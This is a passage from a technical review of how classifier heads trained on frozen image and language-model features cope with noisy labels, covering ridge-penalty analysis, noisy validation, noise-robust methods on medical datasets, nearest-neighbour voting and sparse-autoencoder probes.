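The noisy labels can be written as Ŷ = Y + E, where Y holds the correct labels and E the errors. A cat labelled "dog" has −1 in the cat column of E and +1 in the dog column. Because the solution is linear in the labels, the errors change the scores only by adding Σ bᵢuᵢ(uᵢᵀE). This term depends only on the projection of E onto the d feature directions uᵢ, so the head cannot fit any part of E orthogonal to them.

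On average, flipped labels shrink the right class's lead in the scores, which relative signal strength measures. They also scatter the labels around that average, and a head can memorise this scatter. A column of n random errors spreads evenly over n perpendicular directions, and the features supply d of them. Without a penalty, every bᵢ is 1, so the head fits a share d/n of the noise variance. If d were as large as n, the head could reproduce every wrong label.

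With a penalty, and noise of variance σ² per image, the expected squared error against the correct labels is

$$\frac1n\Big\|Y-\sum_i b_i u_i u_i^\top Y\Big\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i b_i^2.$$

The part without σ² is the bias, the correct signal that the head fails to reproduce. The part with σ² is the variance, the noise that the head fits.

### Sample size and number of features

The table gives the share d/n for several heads and the noise that an unpenalised least-squares head would carry over to a new image. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the average label for a clear image is 0.556 higher for the right class than for each wrong class. The last column gives the typical random error in that difference for roughly Gaussian features.

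| Features | d | Training images n | Share of noise fitted, d/n | Typical error in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,280 | 5,000 | 26% | 0.22 |
| ResNet-18 or VGG-16 | 512 | 5,000 | 10% | 0.13 |
| Any encoder, cut to 60 directions | 60 | 5,000 | 1.2% | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 50,000 | 4.1% | 0.08 |
| A vision transformer with 768 features | 768 | 50,000 | 1.5% | 0.05 |

An error of 0.22 is usually too small to reverse a lead of 0.556. But when an image is ambiguous and its correct class leads by only 0.3 in the clean probabilities, symmetric noise shrinks that lead to 0.17. This is less than the typical error, so the head will often pick the wrong class. With 60 directions, or with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the head would usually classify the same image correctly.

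This is probably a large part of why the heads in the previous section held up so well. Zhu and colleagues trained on the full CIFAR-10 set, where even the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 give a share of about 4%.

### The penalty and early stopping

The penalty lets a head use many features without fitting much noise, provided the class information is in the strong directions (those with large λ). Suppose a class direction has λ = 1 and a minor direction has λ = 0.01. With β = 0.1, the head keeps 91% of the label component along the class direction and 9% along the minor one. Noise variance scales with the square of these fractions, so the head keeps 83% of it along the class direction but only 0.8% along the minor one.

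A default penalty is unsafe for the same reason. The penalty's effect depends on the size of β relative to the λs, and the λs depend on the scale of the features and the number of images. Multiplying every feature by ten raises every λ a hundredfold, so a fixed β then restrains the head far less.

Early stopping works in a similar way. If gradient descent starts from zero weights with step size η, then after t steps it has fitted a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ of the labels' projection on direction i. If ηλ is 0.5 for a class direction and 0.005 for a minor one, the head has fitted 99.9% of the class direction and 5% of the minor one after 10 steps. After 1,000 steps it has fitted more than 99% of both. A head therefore learns the correct pattern first and the individual errors later, as whole networks tend to do.

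### Why contrastive features should resist noise

According to the ridge formula, features suited to noisy labels have a few strong directions that line up with the classes and very weak directions elsewhere. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) prove that, under two assumptions, contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR, produces such features.

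Both assumptions concern the altered copies of images on which contrastive learning trains. Picture a network of all possible copies, in which the link between two copies has a weight equal to the probability that both come from the same original image. Each class may contain several sub-classes, as "fruit" contains apples and oranges. The assumptions are:

- Sub-classes are compact. For any three copies from one sub-class, the links from one of them to the other two have nearly equal weights, with a ratio between 1/(1 + δ) and 1 + δ for some small δ.
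- Sub-classes are distinguishable. A link between copies from different sub-classes has at most ξ times the weight of a link within a sub-class, for some small ξ.

They analyse a contrastive loss similar to SimCLR's. The features that minimise this loss are the ones that best reproduce the network of links, after a standard rescaling, in the dimensions available. If ξ is zero, the network splits into separate blocks, one per sub-class. Each block has one direction of strength exactly 1, along which all images of the sub-class have nearly the same value. A head that uses this direction gives those images nearly the same score, as needed to fit the correct labels. If δ is also zero, the block has no other direction. For small δ and ξ, the strengths of the remaining directions add up to at most the order of √δ + ξ.

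With K̄ sub-classes of equal size, the expected error of a ridge head on the training images, measured against their correct labels, is then at most

$$\Big(\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\Big)^2+O(\delta+\xi)+\sigma^2\frac{\bar K}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\Big)^2+\sigma^2\,O\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt\delta+\xi}{\beta}\Big).$$

The terms without σ² are the bias. The K̄/n term is the unavoidable noise that enters through the class directions. The last term is the noise that enters through the weak directions, which a larger β reduces. If β is much larger than √δ + ξ but much smaller than 1, the error is about σ²K̄/n. With ten sub-classes and 50,000 images, that is 0.02% of the noise variance, regardless of how many features the encoder has.

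This bound uses Gaussian noise added to the labels. For flipped labels, Xue and colleagues prove that the head predicts the correct label of every training image if ξ is zero and the share of wrong labels stays below

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{n_{\max}}{n_{\min}}\,c_{\max}}$$

minus a term of order √δ/β. Here n_max and n_min are the sizes of the largest and smallest sub-class, and c_max is the largest fraction of a sub-class's wrong labels that go to a single wrong class. With ten classes, equal sub-classes and symmetric noise, c_max is 1/9 and the limit is 90%, the same as the immunity threshold in the previous section. If all errors in a sub-class go to one wrong class, the limit is 50%. Imbalance lowers both figures. If the largest sub-class is three times the size of the smallest, they drop to 75% and 25%.

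The guarantee covers only the images in the training set. To check whether this matters, Xue and colleagues trained linear classifiers on SimCLR features of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20%, 50% and 80% symmetric noise and 40% class-dependent noise. Accuracy on the training images, measured against their correct labels, followed test accuracy closely, especially when noise was heavy. At the same noise level, results were worse on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to its larger number of sub-classes. In their appendix, links between sub-classes disturb the strengths and directions by an amount of order K̄^(5/2)ξ. K̄^(5/2) is about 316 for ten sub-classes and 100,000 for a hundred, so the guarantee for CIFAR-100 requires a very small ξ.

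None of these experiments estimates δ or ξ for real images. The nearest to a direct test examined a whole ResNet-32 network, not a linear head. It measured the network's Jacobian, a matrix that records how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights and plays the role of F early in fine-tuning. SimCLR pretraining greatly shrank the small singular values, as the theory suggests, but hardly changed the Jacobian's alignment with the classes. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ten strongest directions contained 10.1% of the squared length of the correct labels, against 10.0% in a network with random weights. Whether the features of real frozen encoders have both properties remains open.

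### A head that did overfit

Wang and Zhang measured both properties, though on encoders trained on ImageNet's human labels rather than by contrastive learning. They computed the principal components of the frozen features from three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0). These components are the directions vᵢ of the ridge formula after centring the features, in order of decreasing variance, and computing them requires no labels.

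For every encoder, the first 40 components held at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages, and about ten were enough for 90% of it. But the first 60 components held only 71% of the total variance for ResNet-18, 73% for VGG-16 and 59% for EfficientNet-B0, which needed 443 components to reach 90%. So these encoders had the strong class directions that Xue and colleagues describe, but they also had a long tail of moderately strong directions that carry little class information, and a head can use that tail to fit wrong labels.

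To test this, they trained a logistic regression with noisy labels on only the strongest components, using a range of cut-offs. The training set was 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they also projected the features onto the same number of random directions. The table shows the results with 40% symmetric noise, averaged over three runs.

| | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
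| Number of features | 512 | 512 | 1,280 |
| All features, correct labels | 82.6 | 80.7 | 88.8 |
| All features, noisy labels, default penalty | 64.0 | 60.4 | 49.0 |
| Best number of components, noisy labels | 76.7 | 73.2 | 85.0 |
| Approximate number of components at the best result | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Gain from principal components | 12.7 | 12.8 | 36.0 |
| Gain from random directions | 7.1 | 6.7 | 27.0 |

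The encoder that performed best with clean labels performed worst with noisy ones. With 20% noise, its accuracy dropped the most, to 68.3%, but reducing its features to about 60 components raised accuracy to 86.1%. Discarding components didn't help when the labels were correct, so the drop came from the interaction between the extra components and the wrong labels.

Projecting onto random directions also helped, because any reduction in d shrinks the share d/n. It helped less because each random direction mixes class information with everything else, so using fewer directions discards signal along with noise. In terms of the ridge formula, random projection lowers the variance but adds more bias.

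### Why the loss was larger than d/n suggests

The loss was larger when d/n was larger. The two encoders with 512 features lost 19 and 20 points, and the one with 1,280 lost 40. But an error of 0.22 in a lead of 0.556 seems too small to explain a 40-point loss. The formula is for least squares, and it only roughly describes the logistic regression heads used here.

Logistic regression puts a heavy loss on a confident prediction that contradicts the label, so a mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the boundary has a large effect on the weights. If a linear boundary can separate the training labels perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and without a penalty no best set of weights exists. According to *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (2019), a major advantage of a penalty is that it makes a solution possible in such cases. When an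 unpenalised solution exists but the number of features is not small compared with the number of examples, the fitted weights are too large on average, and they vary more from sample to sample than the classical formulas predict (*The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, 2020). Scaling all the weights up by the same factor would not change the ranking of the classes, but the extra variance can.

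Wang and Zhang used only a weak penalty. They left C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, at scikit-learn's default of 1. Scikit-learn multiplies the loss summed over all images by C, so the same C means a lighter penalty per image as the dataset grows. Wang and Zhang also let the optimiser run for up to 1,000 steps, ten times the largest limit that Zhu and colleagues tried.

### A tuned penalty does better than discarding features

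Other results from the same experiments make the 49.0% less alarming. Wang and Zhang split the 5,000 images into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, corrupted only the training labels, and chose the settings that scored best on the validation images. They compared a head that used all features, with only the penalty tuned, to one with both the penalty and the number of components tuned. The table gives clean test accuracy.

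| Encoder | Noise | All features, default penalty | Fewer components, tuned penalty | All features, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 72.2 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 61.4 | 75.9 | 78.6 |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 69.1 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 58.2 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 69.9 | 86.0 | 87.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 50.2 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

The head that kept every feature scored higher in all six settings, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. A possible reason, based on the ridge formula, is that cutting components sets each factor bᵢ to either 1 or 0, while a penalty shrinks weak directions gradually and so keeps some of their useful information. For this reason, Wang and Zhang present the cut-off experiment as a way to find where a head overfits, and recommend ordinary penalty tuning to anyone who only wants an accurate classifier.

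Most of the failure therefore came from the penalty. With the penalty tuned, EfficientNet-B0 at 40% noise scored 2.9 points below its clean-label result, despite having 1,000 fewer training images. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 scored 4.0 and 5.1 points below theirs. These losses are still much larger than the DINOv2 head's 0.15-point loss, but that head had more than ten times the data and better features.

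The results were different on CIFAR-100, where using all the features was best at 20% noise. At 40% noise, keeping 60 components raised accuracy by 1.7 points over the default head. The gain was 4.3 points at 60% noise (33.0% against 28.7%) and 4.6 at 80% (19.0% against 14.5%). The averages of 100 classes can differ along as many as 99 directions, so keeping only 60 probably discards real class information, which is worthwhile only when noise is heavy. Accuracy was low in any case, since 5,000 images are only 50 per class.

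The evidence comes only from small subsets, artificial symmetric noise and three networks of an older type. Wang and Zhang propose testing self-supervised encoders, transformers and different ratios of images to features next. The algebra suggests that the ratio matters for any encoder, but an encoder with a shorter tail of moderate directions would be affected less at the same ratio.

### Choosing the penalty with noisy validation labels

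The tuned results above relied on 1,000 correct validation labels, which someone with a noisy dataset may not have. The obvious substitute is to choose the settings by agreement with held-out noisy labels, as Zhu and colleagues did. This takes little compute because the encoder processes each image only once.

For symmetric noise, this substitute works on average. If a head's clean accuracy is A, a fraction r of the labels is wrong and there are K classes, its expected accuracy against fresh noisy labels is

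$$\frac{r}{K-1} + \Big(1-\frac{rK}{K-1}\Big)A.$$

The second factor is the relative signal strength. As long as it is positive, a head with higher clean accuracy also has higher expected noisy accuracy. With ten classes and 40% noise, the tuned EfficientNet-B0 head, which scored 85.9% on clean labels, should score about 52.2% on noisy ones. The default head, which scored 50.2%, should score 32.3%. With 1,000 validation images, the standard error of each figure is about 1.6 points, so noisy labels would have been enough to show that the default head was worse. They could not have distinguished the tuned head on full features from the one on truncated features, because the 0.6-point difference between them shrinks to 0.3 on noisy labels.

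Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) extend the argument to class-dependent noise in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They prove that a perfect classifier, if one exists, also has the highest accuracy on the noisy labels when the largest entry in each row of the transition matrix is on the diagonal, as immunity requires. They add that, with 1,000 noisy validation images, a classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its true noisy accuracy by more than 4.8 points at most 1% of the time, and they conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable.

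That conclusion is a little strong, because converting a difference in noisy accuracy into clean accuracy means dividing it by the smallest lead in the transition matrix. A 4.8-point difference becomes 8.6 points under 40% symmetric noise, and 24 points under the matrix with cats, dogs and trucks, where "cat" leads "dog" by only 0.2.

The theorem also guarantees only that a perfect classifier ranks first, not that two imperfect ones are ranked correctly. With the same matrix, suppose one head calls 4% of trucks cats, and another calls 15% of cats dogs. Each misclassified truck reduces the number of agreements with the labels by one, because annotators never mislabel trucks. Each cat called a dog reduces it by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The second head therefore scores higher on the noisy labels, even though it makes almost four times as many mistakes.

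Validating on noisy labels has mostly worked in experiments, although the best evidence comes from choosing when to stop training whole networks. Chen and colleagues held out 5,000 noisy CIFAR-10 images and kept the network from the epoch (pass through the data) that scored best on them. At 40% symmetric noise, that network reached 90.1% clean accuracy, compared with 74.2% at the end of training. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with real labelling errors, selecting with 14,000 noisy labels gave 69.1% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the same number of clean labels.

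Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, ran a similar test on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes. With 50% symmetric noise and ordinary training, the epoch chosen using noisy labels had 93.0% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for the best epoch and 52.3% for the last epochs. With 50% instance-dependent noise, the chosen epoch was again within half a percentage point of the best. Selecting on noisy labels was less reliable for some special training methods. For T-Revision, which estimates the noise transition matrix, the chosen epoch had 63.4% accuracy and the best had 74.1%. At 90% noise, every epoch of ordinary training had poor accuracy, so selection could not help.

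The closest evidence for heads comes from Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*. They tested 13 methods for learning from crowd workers' labels on 35 variants of five real datasets. For 21 of the variants, the classifier was a small neural network on top of a frozen encoder, either DINOv2 for images or MPNet for sentences. For each method they sampled 50 combinations of settings, including weight penalty and number of epochs, and compared them by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, validating on the rest, and rotating the parts. Default settings did consistently poorly. Settings chosen with noisy labels ranked only slightly behind those chosen with correct labels, and even a simple majority vote among the workers' labels was useful for comparing settings. These results are average rankings, so they don't show how many points of accuracy are lost by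 choosing settings with noisy labels.

Cross-validation also tends to respond appropriately to label noise, by choosing simpler models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports that cross-validation chose fewer boosted decision trees when experimenters flipped more labels at random. If it behaved the same way with a linear head, it would choose a stronger penalty for noisier data.

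However, noisy labels can lead to the wrong choice among finished models. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) compared the model that scored best on noisy labels with the one that was really best, in 18 collections of models. The model chosen on noisy labels was 1.0 to 15.9 points less accurate, with a gap of 3.5 points on ImageNet. Choosing a penalty for one head is easier when the candidates differ as much as the default and tuned heads did, but the result suggests that noisy labels can't be trusted to choose between close candidates.

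Noisy validation is least trustworthy when the errors follow a pattern. The formula for noisy accuracy assumes that wrong validation labels are unrelated to the head's mistakes. If annotators regularly call blurred cats dogs, the validation labels contain the same error as the training labels, and a head that has learned the error scores higher than one that hasn't. Herde and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Inouye and colleagues in which ordinary validation misled researchers under localised, systematic label noise. Inouye and colleagues did better by adding artificial noise, based on an estimate of the real noise, to the training labels but not the validation labels, which penalised models that fit spurious patterns. Without such an estimate, some correct labels are needed to tell whether a head has learned the annotators' errors, because more noisy validation data only makes the estimate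 of noisy accuracy more precise.

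## Whether noise-robust methods still help when the features are frozen

A tuned regularisation penalty largely stops a linear head from memorising random label errors, so noise-robust methods have less room to improve accuracy. On DINOv2 features, Zhu and colleagues found that four noise-robust training methods changed accuracy by about a point at most compared with ordinary training. But they tested CIFAR photographs, where every class has the same number of images and the encoder separates the classes almost perfectly. On medical images, where neither is true, Li and Wang found gaps of ten points between ordinary and noise-robust heads.

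### Eight methods on skin and blood images

Li and Wang computed features with three frozen encoders: DINOv2, BiomedCLIP (trained on biomedical images and their captions) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their skin dataset, ISIC2019, has 25,331 images covering eight diagnoses, including 12,875 common moles but only 239 dermatofibromas, which are benign growths. BloodMNIST has 17,092 images of eight types of blood cell, with the largest type about five times as common as the smallest. They added symmetric label noise and class-dependent label noise, which confuses similar classes, such as melanoma with moles.

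Every method except the linear probe trains a head with one hidden layer of 256 units (about 200,000 weights with DINOv2 features). The table gives balanced accuracy on ISIC2019 with DINOv2 features, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Clean labels | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 62.2 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary head | 68.4 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
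| Label smoothing (softens the training targets) | 69.3 | 54.2 | 46.3 | 55.1 |
| Self-paced oversampling | 67.7 | 53.2 | 46.1 | 53.0 |
| DivideMix | 62.1 | 56.5 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| Co-Teaching | 63.2 | 59.2 | 50.5 | 35.1 |
| Agreement cascade | 66.0 | 58.4 | 51.9 | 56.7 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 63.4 | 58.0 | 55.6 | 53.3 |

With 40% symmetric noise, early-learning regularisation beat the linear probe by 14.7 points. Some of that gap comes from its larger head, so the fairer comparison is with the same head under ordinary training, which it beat by 10.2 points. When the labels were clean, it lowered accuracy by five points. Under class-dependent noise it did no better than ordinary training, and the best method was the cascade, which trains only on examples whose labels an earlier classifier agrees with. Early-learning regularisation's lead over the cascade under symmetric noise and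 the cascade's lead under class-dependent noise were both statistically significant.

The blood-cell images are much easier, but the ordinary head's balanced accuracy still fell from 98.5% to 89.4% with 40% symmetric noise and to 82.3% with 40% class-dependent noise. Early-learning regularisation scored 97.3% and 96.3% under the same two conditions. This is the clearest evidence that a robust method can help on good frozen features, though the head had more than ten weights for every image and could easily memorise errors. The first version of the study did not test a linear head on these images, which would have had about 6,000 weights.

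Li and Wang later expanded the study to five medical datasets, 150 combinations of dataset, encoder and noise, and 6,000 training runs. The revision, *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models*, reports no overall winner. Early-learning regularisation came first in 49 of the 150 combinations, and the cascade had the best average rank, 2.51 out of eight. The choice of method made a difference of 4.5 points with clean labels and 18.8 points with 40% class-dependent noise. Someone who doesn't know what kind of noise their labels contain could therefore easily pick a method that does worse than ordinary training.

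The baselines may be weaker than necessary. Li and Wang mention only dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping as guards against overfitting in the ordinary head, and Wang and Zhang found that a tuned penalty on large weights recovers a lot of accuracy. But this probably doesn't explain the linear probe's 21-point drop, because its ratio of features to training images (d/n = 768/17,732, or about 4%) is similar to that of the linear heads that held up well on CIFAR-10. The unequal class sizes are a more likely cause.

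### What noise does to rare classes

Suppose annotators mislabel 40% of the ISIC2019 images at random, with errors spread evenly over the seven wrong classes. Of the 239 dermatofibromas, about 143 keep their label. Of the other 25,092 images, about 10,037 get a wrong label, and one seventh of those, or 1,434, are labelled as dermatofibromas. Only 9% of the 1,577 images with that label are then correct. By the same arithmetic, 92% of the images labelled as common moles are correct.

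The immunity condition still holds with these figures. An image that clearly shows a dermatofibroma gets the right label 60% of the time and each wrong one only 5.7% of the time, so a head that predicts the most common label for such images would still classify it correctly. Label noise becomes a problem when the head must also do well on rare classes.

Engineers usually handle class imbalance by weighting each example in inverse proportion to the size of its class, but the noise makes the classes look more balanced than they are. With correct labels, a dermatofibroma would count 54 times as much as a mole. In the noisy data, 8,437 images are labeled as moles and 1,577 as dermatofibromas, so a dermatofibroma counts only 5.3 times as much.

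For an image that could be either class, the head that maximises balanced accuracy answers "dermatofibroma" whenever the probability of dermatofibroma exceeds 1.8%. A head that learns the noisy label probabilities perfectly, and uses class weights computed from the noisy counts, gives that answer only above about 8.5%. It misses the cases in between, and more data with the same noise won't fix this.

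Using the true class counts with noisy labels would be much worse. A clear photograph of a mole has a 5.7% chance of being labelled "dermatofibroma". The weighting multiplies that chance by 54, which makes it larger than the 60% chance of the correct label, so the head would call every mole a dermatofibroma. A correct weighting requires an estimate of the noise as well as the class sizes. Li and Wang trained with a class-weighted loss. If they took the weights from the noisy labels, this effect may account for part of the drop they measured.

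### Selecting examples by their loss

Many noise-robust methods keep the training examples with the smallest loss. Co-Teaching, for example, trains two networks, and each picks the low-loss examples that the other learns from. In the first version of their paper, Li and Wang wrote that this criterion "fundamentally fails" on frozen features. The revision presents the failure as a case study of one high-risk setting.

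Their main evidence is the overlap between the loss distributions of correctly and wrongly labelled images, measured as the area they share. On DINOv2 features, it was 53% with 20% symmetric noise and 61% with 40% noise of either kind. They cite 20–30% as typical when part of the encoder is also trained. The loss is still informative at the higher overlaps. If correct and wrong labels were equally common, the best rule based on the loss would sort 73% of the labels correctly at 53% overlap and about 70% at 61%.

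A method that selects examples also needs only a clean subset, so only the examples with the lowest loss matter. Li and Wang compared two ways to pick such a subset. One ranks the images by loss, and the other keeps those whose given label matches a classifier's prediction. The table shows the share of selected images with correct labels when both methods select the same number. Random selection would give 60%.

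| Noise | Share of images selected | Prediction agreement | Loss ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric | 38.9% | 82.2% | 95.2% |
| 40% class-dependent | 40.7% | 79.2% | 82.2% |

Loss ranking was more precise than agreement under both kinds of noise. Li and Wang stress that its precision dropped by 13 points from one kind to the other while that of agreement dropped by only three, but agreement was more stable only because it was less precise to begin with. They also note that loss ranking was only 68.4% precise under class-dependent noise when it selected about 60% of the images. That figure can't be compared directly with agreement's precision, because agreement fixes its own selection rate and can't select 60% of the images. The practical advantage of agreement is that it needs no estimate of the noise rate.

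The cascade uses agreement between predictions and labels to select training images. A linear classifier learns from all the images, a small network learns from those whose labels match the linear classifier's predictions, and a third network learns from those whose labels also match the small network's predictions. Li and Wang adapted the method from *Curriculum Fine-tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Medical Image Classification* (2024), in which the later stages also adapt the encoder.

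They attribute a gain of up to 10.8 points to the filtering, but that figure compares a filtered network with an unfiltered linear classifier. Compared with the ordinary head, which has the same architecture as the filtered network, one stage of filtering added 6.3 points with 40% symmetric noise and 2.9 with 40% class-dependent noise, but did 1.8 points worse with clean labels. Their original ablation varies the number of stages but not the selection rule, so it can't show whether a cascade based on loss would have done better.

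Loss-based selection failed badly in one case. With 40% class-dependent noise on ISIC2019, Co-Teaching had 68.1% overall accuracy. It correctly identified 82.5% of the moles and 83.9% of the basal cell carcinomas, but none of the dermatofibromas, vascular lesions or squamous cell carcinomas, the last of which are malignant. Its balanced accuracy was 35.1%, and no higher on the features of the other two encoders. With the same noise, Co-Teaching reached 94.1% on the more balanced blood-cell images.

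Li and Wang attribute the collapse to the global ranking of losses. Images from common classes fill the low-loss end, and noise that confuses particular diagnoses further raises the losses of rare ones. Because dermatofibromas make up only 1% of the data, Co-Teaching can discard all of them with little change in its average loss. The class sizes printed beside the results call for a little caution, because they include 253 dermatofibromas in a dataset that has 239. However, the collapse is too large and too consistent across encoders for this error to explain.

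Ma and colleagues compared ten noise-robust methods on seven medical datasets and also found that class imbalance affects selection-based methods. They concluded that current methods are inadequate under heavy and real-world noise. To address the imbalance, their own variant sets a separate selection threshold for each class, which improved semi-supervised methods on datasets with real labelling errors.

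### Voting among neighbours

Some noise-robust methods don't train a head. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, by Francesco Di Salvo and colleagues, introduces one called WANN, a weighted nearest-neighbour vote.

WANN first scores the reliability of each training label. It checks whether the label matches the majority vote of the image's 11 nearest neighbours in feature space. If not, it tries 13 neighbours, then 15, and so on up to 51. The reliability is 1/k, where k is the first number of neighbours that gives a match, or 1/51 if none does.

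To classify a new image, WANN finds the nearest training image and uses its k as the size of the neighbourhood. Each neighbour then votes for its own label with a weight equal to its reliability. Suppose five of a new image's 11 neighbours are labelled "cat" with reliability 1/11, and the other six are labelled "dog" with reliability 1/51. An unweighted vote would choose "dog", but the weighted vote chooses "cat" by 0.45 to 0.12. The weights differ by a factor of at most 4.6, so a large enough group of wrong labels can still outvote the correct ones. If most of an image's neighbours share the same wrong label, they also raise one another's reliability.

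Di Salvo and colleagues compared WANN with linear heads trained with 14 loss functions on features from the large version of DINOv2. The table gives accuracy for some of these losses. The active negative loss combines terms designed to limit the influence of wrong labels. DermaMNIST has 7,007 training images of skin lesions in seven classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100N | CIFAR-10, 500 images, 60% symmetric | DermaMNIST, clean | DermaMNIST, 40% instance-dependent |
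|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-entropy | 93.20 | 83.10 | 68.41 | 78.82 | 54.57 |
| Linear, mean absolute error | 95.79 | 86.08 | 83.98 | 73.38 | 58.76 |
| Linear, early-learning regularisation | 97.72 | 86.10 | 85.26 | 70.58 | 59.57 |
| Linear, active negative loss | 98.28 | 84.98 | 76.20 | 42.51 | 30.63 |
| WANN | 97.21 | 85.44 | 93.08 | 73.07 | 67.49 |

WANN's advantage is largest when there are few images. With 500 training images and 1,024 features, a linear head without a strong penalty can reproduce every wrong label, so the ridge formula predicts the poor result for cross-entropy. The linear heads also had 250 extra noisy images for validation, which WANN didn't need. With the full CIFAR-N training sets, several robust losses matched or beat WANN. On skin images with clean labels, WANN was almost six points worse than the plain linear head, so it helps there only if the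 labels are noisy enough.

The robust losses did much better in the experiments of Di Salvo and colleagues than in those of Zhu and colleagues. On CIFAR-100N, the two groups got nearly the same accuracy with cross-entropy, 83.10% and 83.17%. Switching to either mean absolute error or early-learning regularisation raised accuracy by three points for Di Salvo and colleagues but lowered it by about half a point for Zhu and colleagues. The labels and the names of the losses are the same, so the difference probably comes from the optimiser and the settings. Di Salvo and colleagues used a fixed recipe, with loss settings already published for such benchmarks.

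On the Worst labels, their cross-entropy head scored 2.5 points below the one that Zhu and colleagues tuned by cross-validation, so comparing against it exaggerates the benefit of the robust losses. But the best of those losses still had an error rate of 1.72%, compared with 4.29% for the tuned head. Even allowing for possible differences between the encoders, this is fairly strong evidence that handling noise can help a linear head trained on labels with human errors. The result depends heavily on the settings, though, since the same active negative loss scored only 42.51% on clean skin images.

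WANN also depends heavily on the encoder. On features from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, it scored 70.95% on CIFAR-100N, behind plain cross-entropy at 74.48% and the best robust loss at 77.92%. Di Salvo and colleagues raised WANN's score to 75.15% by discarding the images with the least reliable labels, then using the remaining labels to project the features onto the directions that best separate the classes. In *Robust Classification under Noisy Labels*, Bozkurt and Ortega (2025) present a later method in the same family that uses the local geometry of the features to judge reliability. They report better robustness than standard and adaptive nearest-neighbour votes on CIFAR-10 and DermaMNIST.

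### Probes on several layers

The features from an encoder's last layer are usually the most useful for classification, but earlier layers contain information too, and *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* tries to use it. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to classify pictures in several styles, such as photographs and cartoons, with 25% of the training labels flipped. They then froze it, trained separate probes at six depths, and tested them on pictures in a style left out of training. Probes on deeper layers were more accurate but also fitted more of the wrong labels.

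Averaging the probes' predictions gave 75.8% accuracy, slightly below the original network's 76.7%. Combining them by the 1979 Dawid–Skene method gave 80.1%. This method treats each probe as an annotator of unknown skill and alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating how often each annotator confuses each pair of classes. Setting aside doubtful training labels and treating those images as unlabelled raised accuracy by only about one more point, to 81.0–81.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the predictions better, which would help with clean labels too. The network had learned from the noisy labels before the researchers froze it, so these probes lack the protection that a separately pretrained encoder offers.

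### Sparse features in language models

Researchers also train probes on the internal activations of language models, for example to detect whether a text is grammatical or a statement is true. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, for instance, each token's activation vector has about 3,500 numbers. That is more than the 1,024 training texts in a typical experiment, so an unpenalised linear probe could fit any set of wrong labels.

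A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a representation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A probe that uses only a few of these features is less able to memorise label errors, as were Wang and Zhang's heads when restricted to the strongest components.

Sparse probes looked promising at first. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results of a project that began with about 60 datasets. At that stage, sparse probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets when 30% of the labels were wrong, and on more than 60% at higher noise rates. One sparse feature that responded to ungrammatical text also seemed to correct errors in a well-known grammar dataset.

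When they extended the work to 113 datasets, the sparse probes on average no longer gave a meaningful improvement over logistic regression on the raw activations at any of 11 noise rates from 0% to 50%. Each sparse probe used the 128 sparse features that differed most between the two labelled groups. They scored both methods on clean test data by the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. Simple baselines also matched the sparse probes at finding problems in datasets.

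Two things may explain this. Logistic regression already had a penalty on large weights, and on image features a tuned penalty did better than discarding directions. The wrong labels also make it harder to choose the right sparse features. If 30% of the labels in two equal groups are flipped, the average difference between the groups shrinks to 40% of its true size, while chance differences among the 16,000 candidate features stay as large as before. Some of the 128 features will therefore be chosen by luck.

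*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports the opposite result. The interpretability company Goodfire built probes on a Llama model to find personal information in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. When Goodfire's researchers changed the labels of 1–50% of the tokens that contained personal information, the sparse probes outperformed probes on raw activations. The researchers suggest that reasons for the difference from Kantamneni and colleagues include a smaller autoencoder, a task that classifies single tokens instead of whole texts, and many messages in Japanese. Their best sparse probe was a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, so the result is weak evidence about linear heads. The noise was also mild in that a corrupted label still marked the token as personal information and only named the wrong kind, such as a phone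 number in place of an address.

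## The case for fine-tuning the encoder on noisy labels

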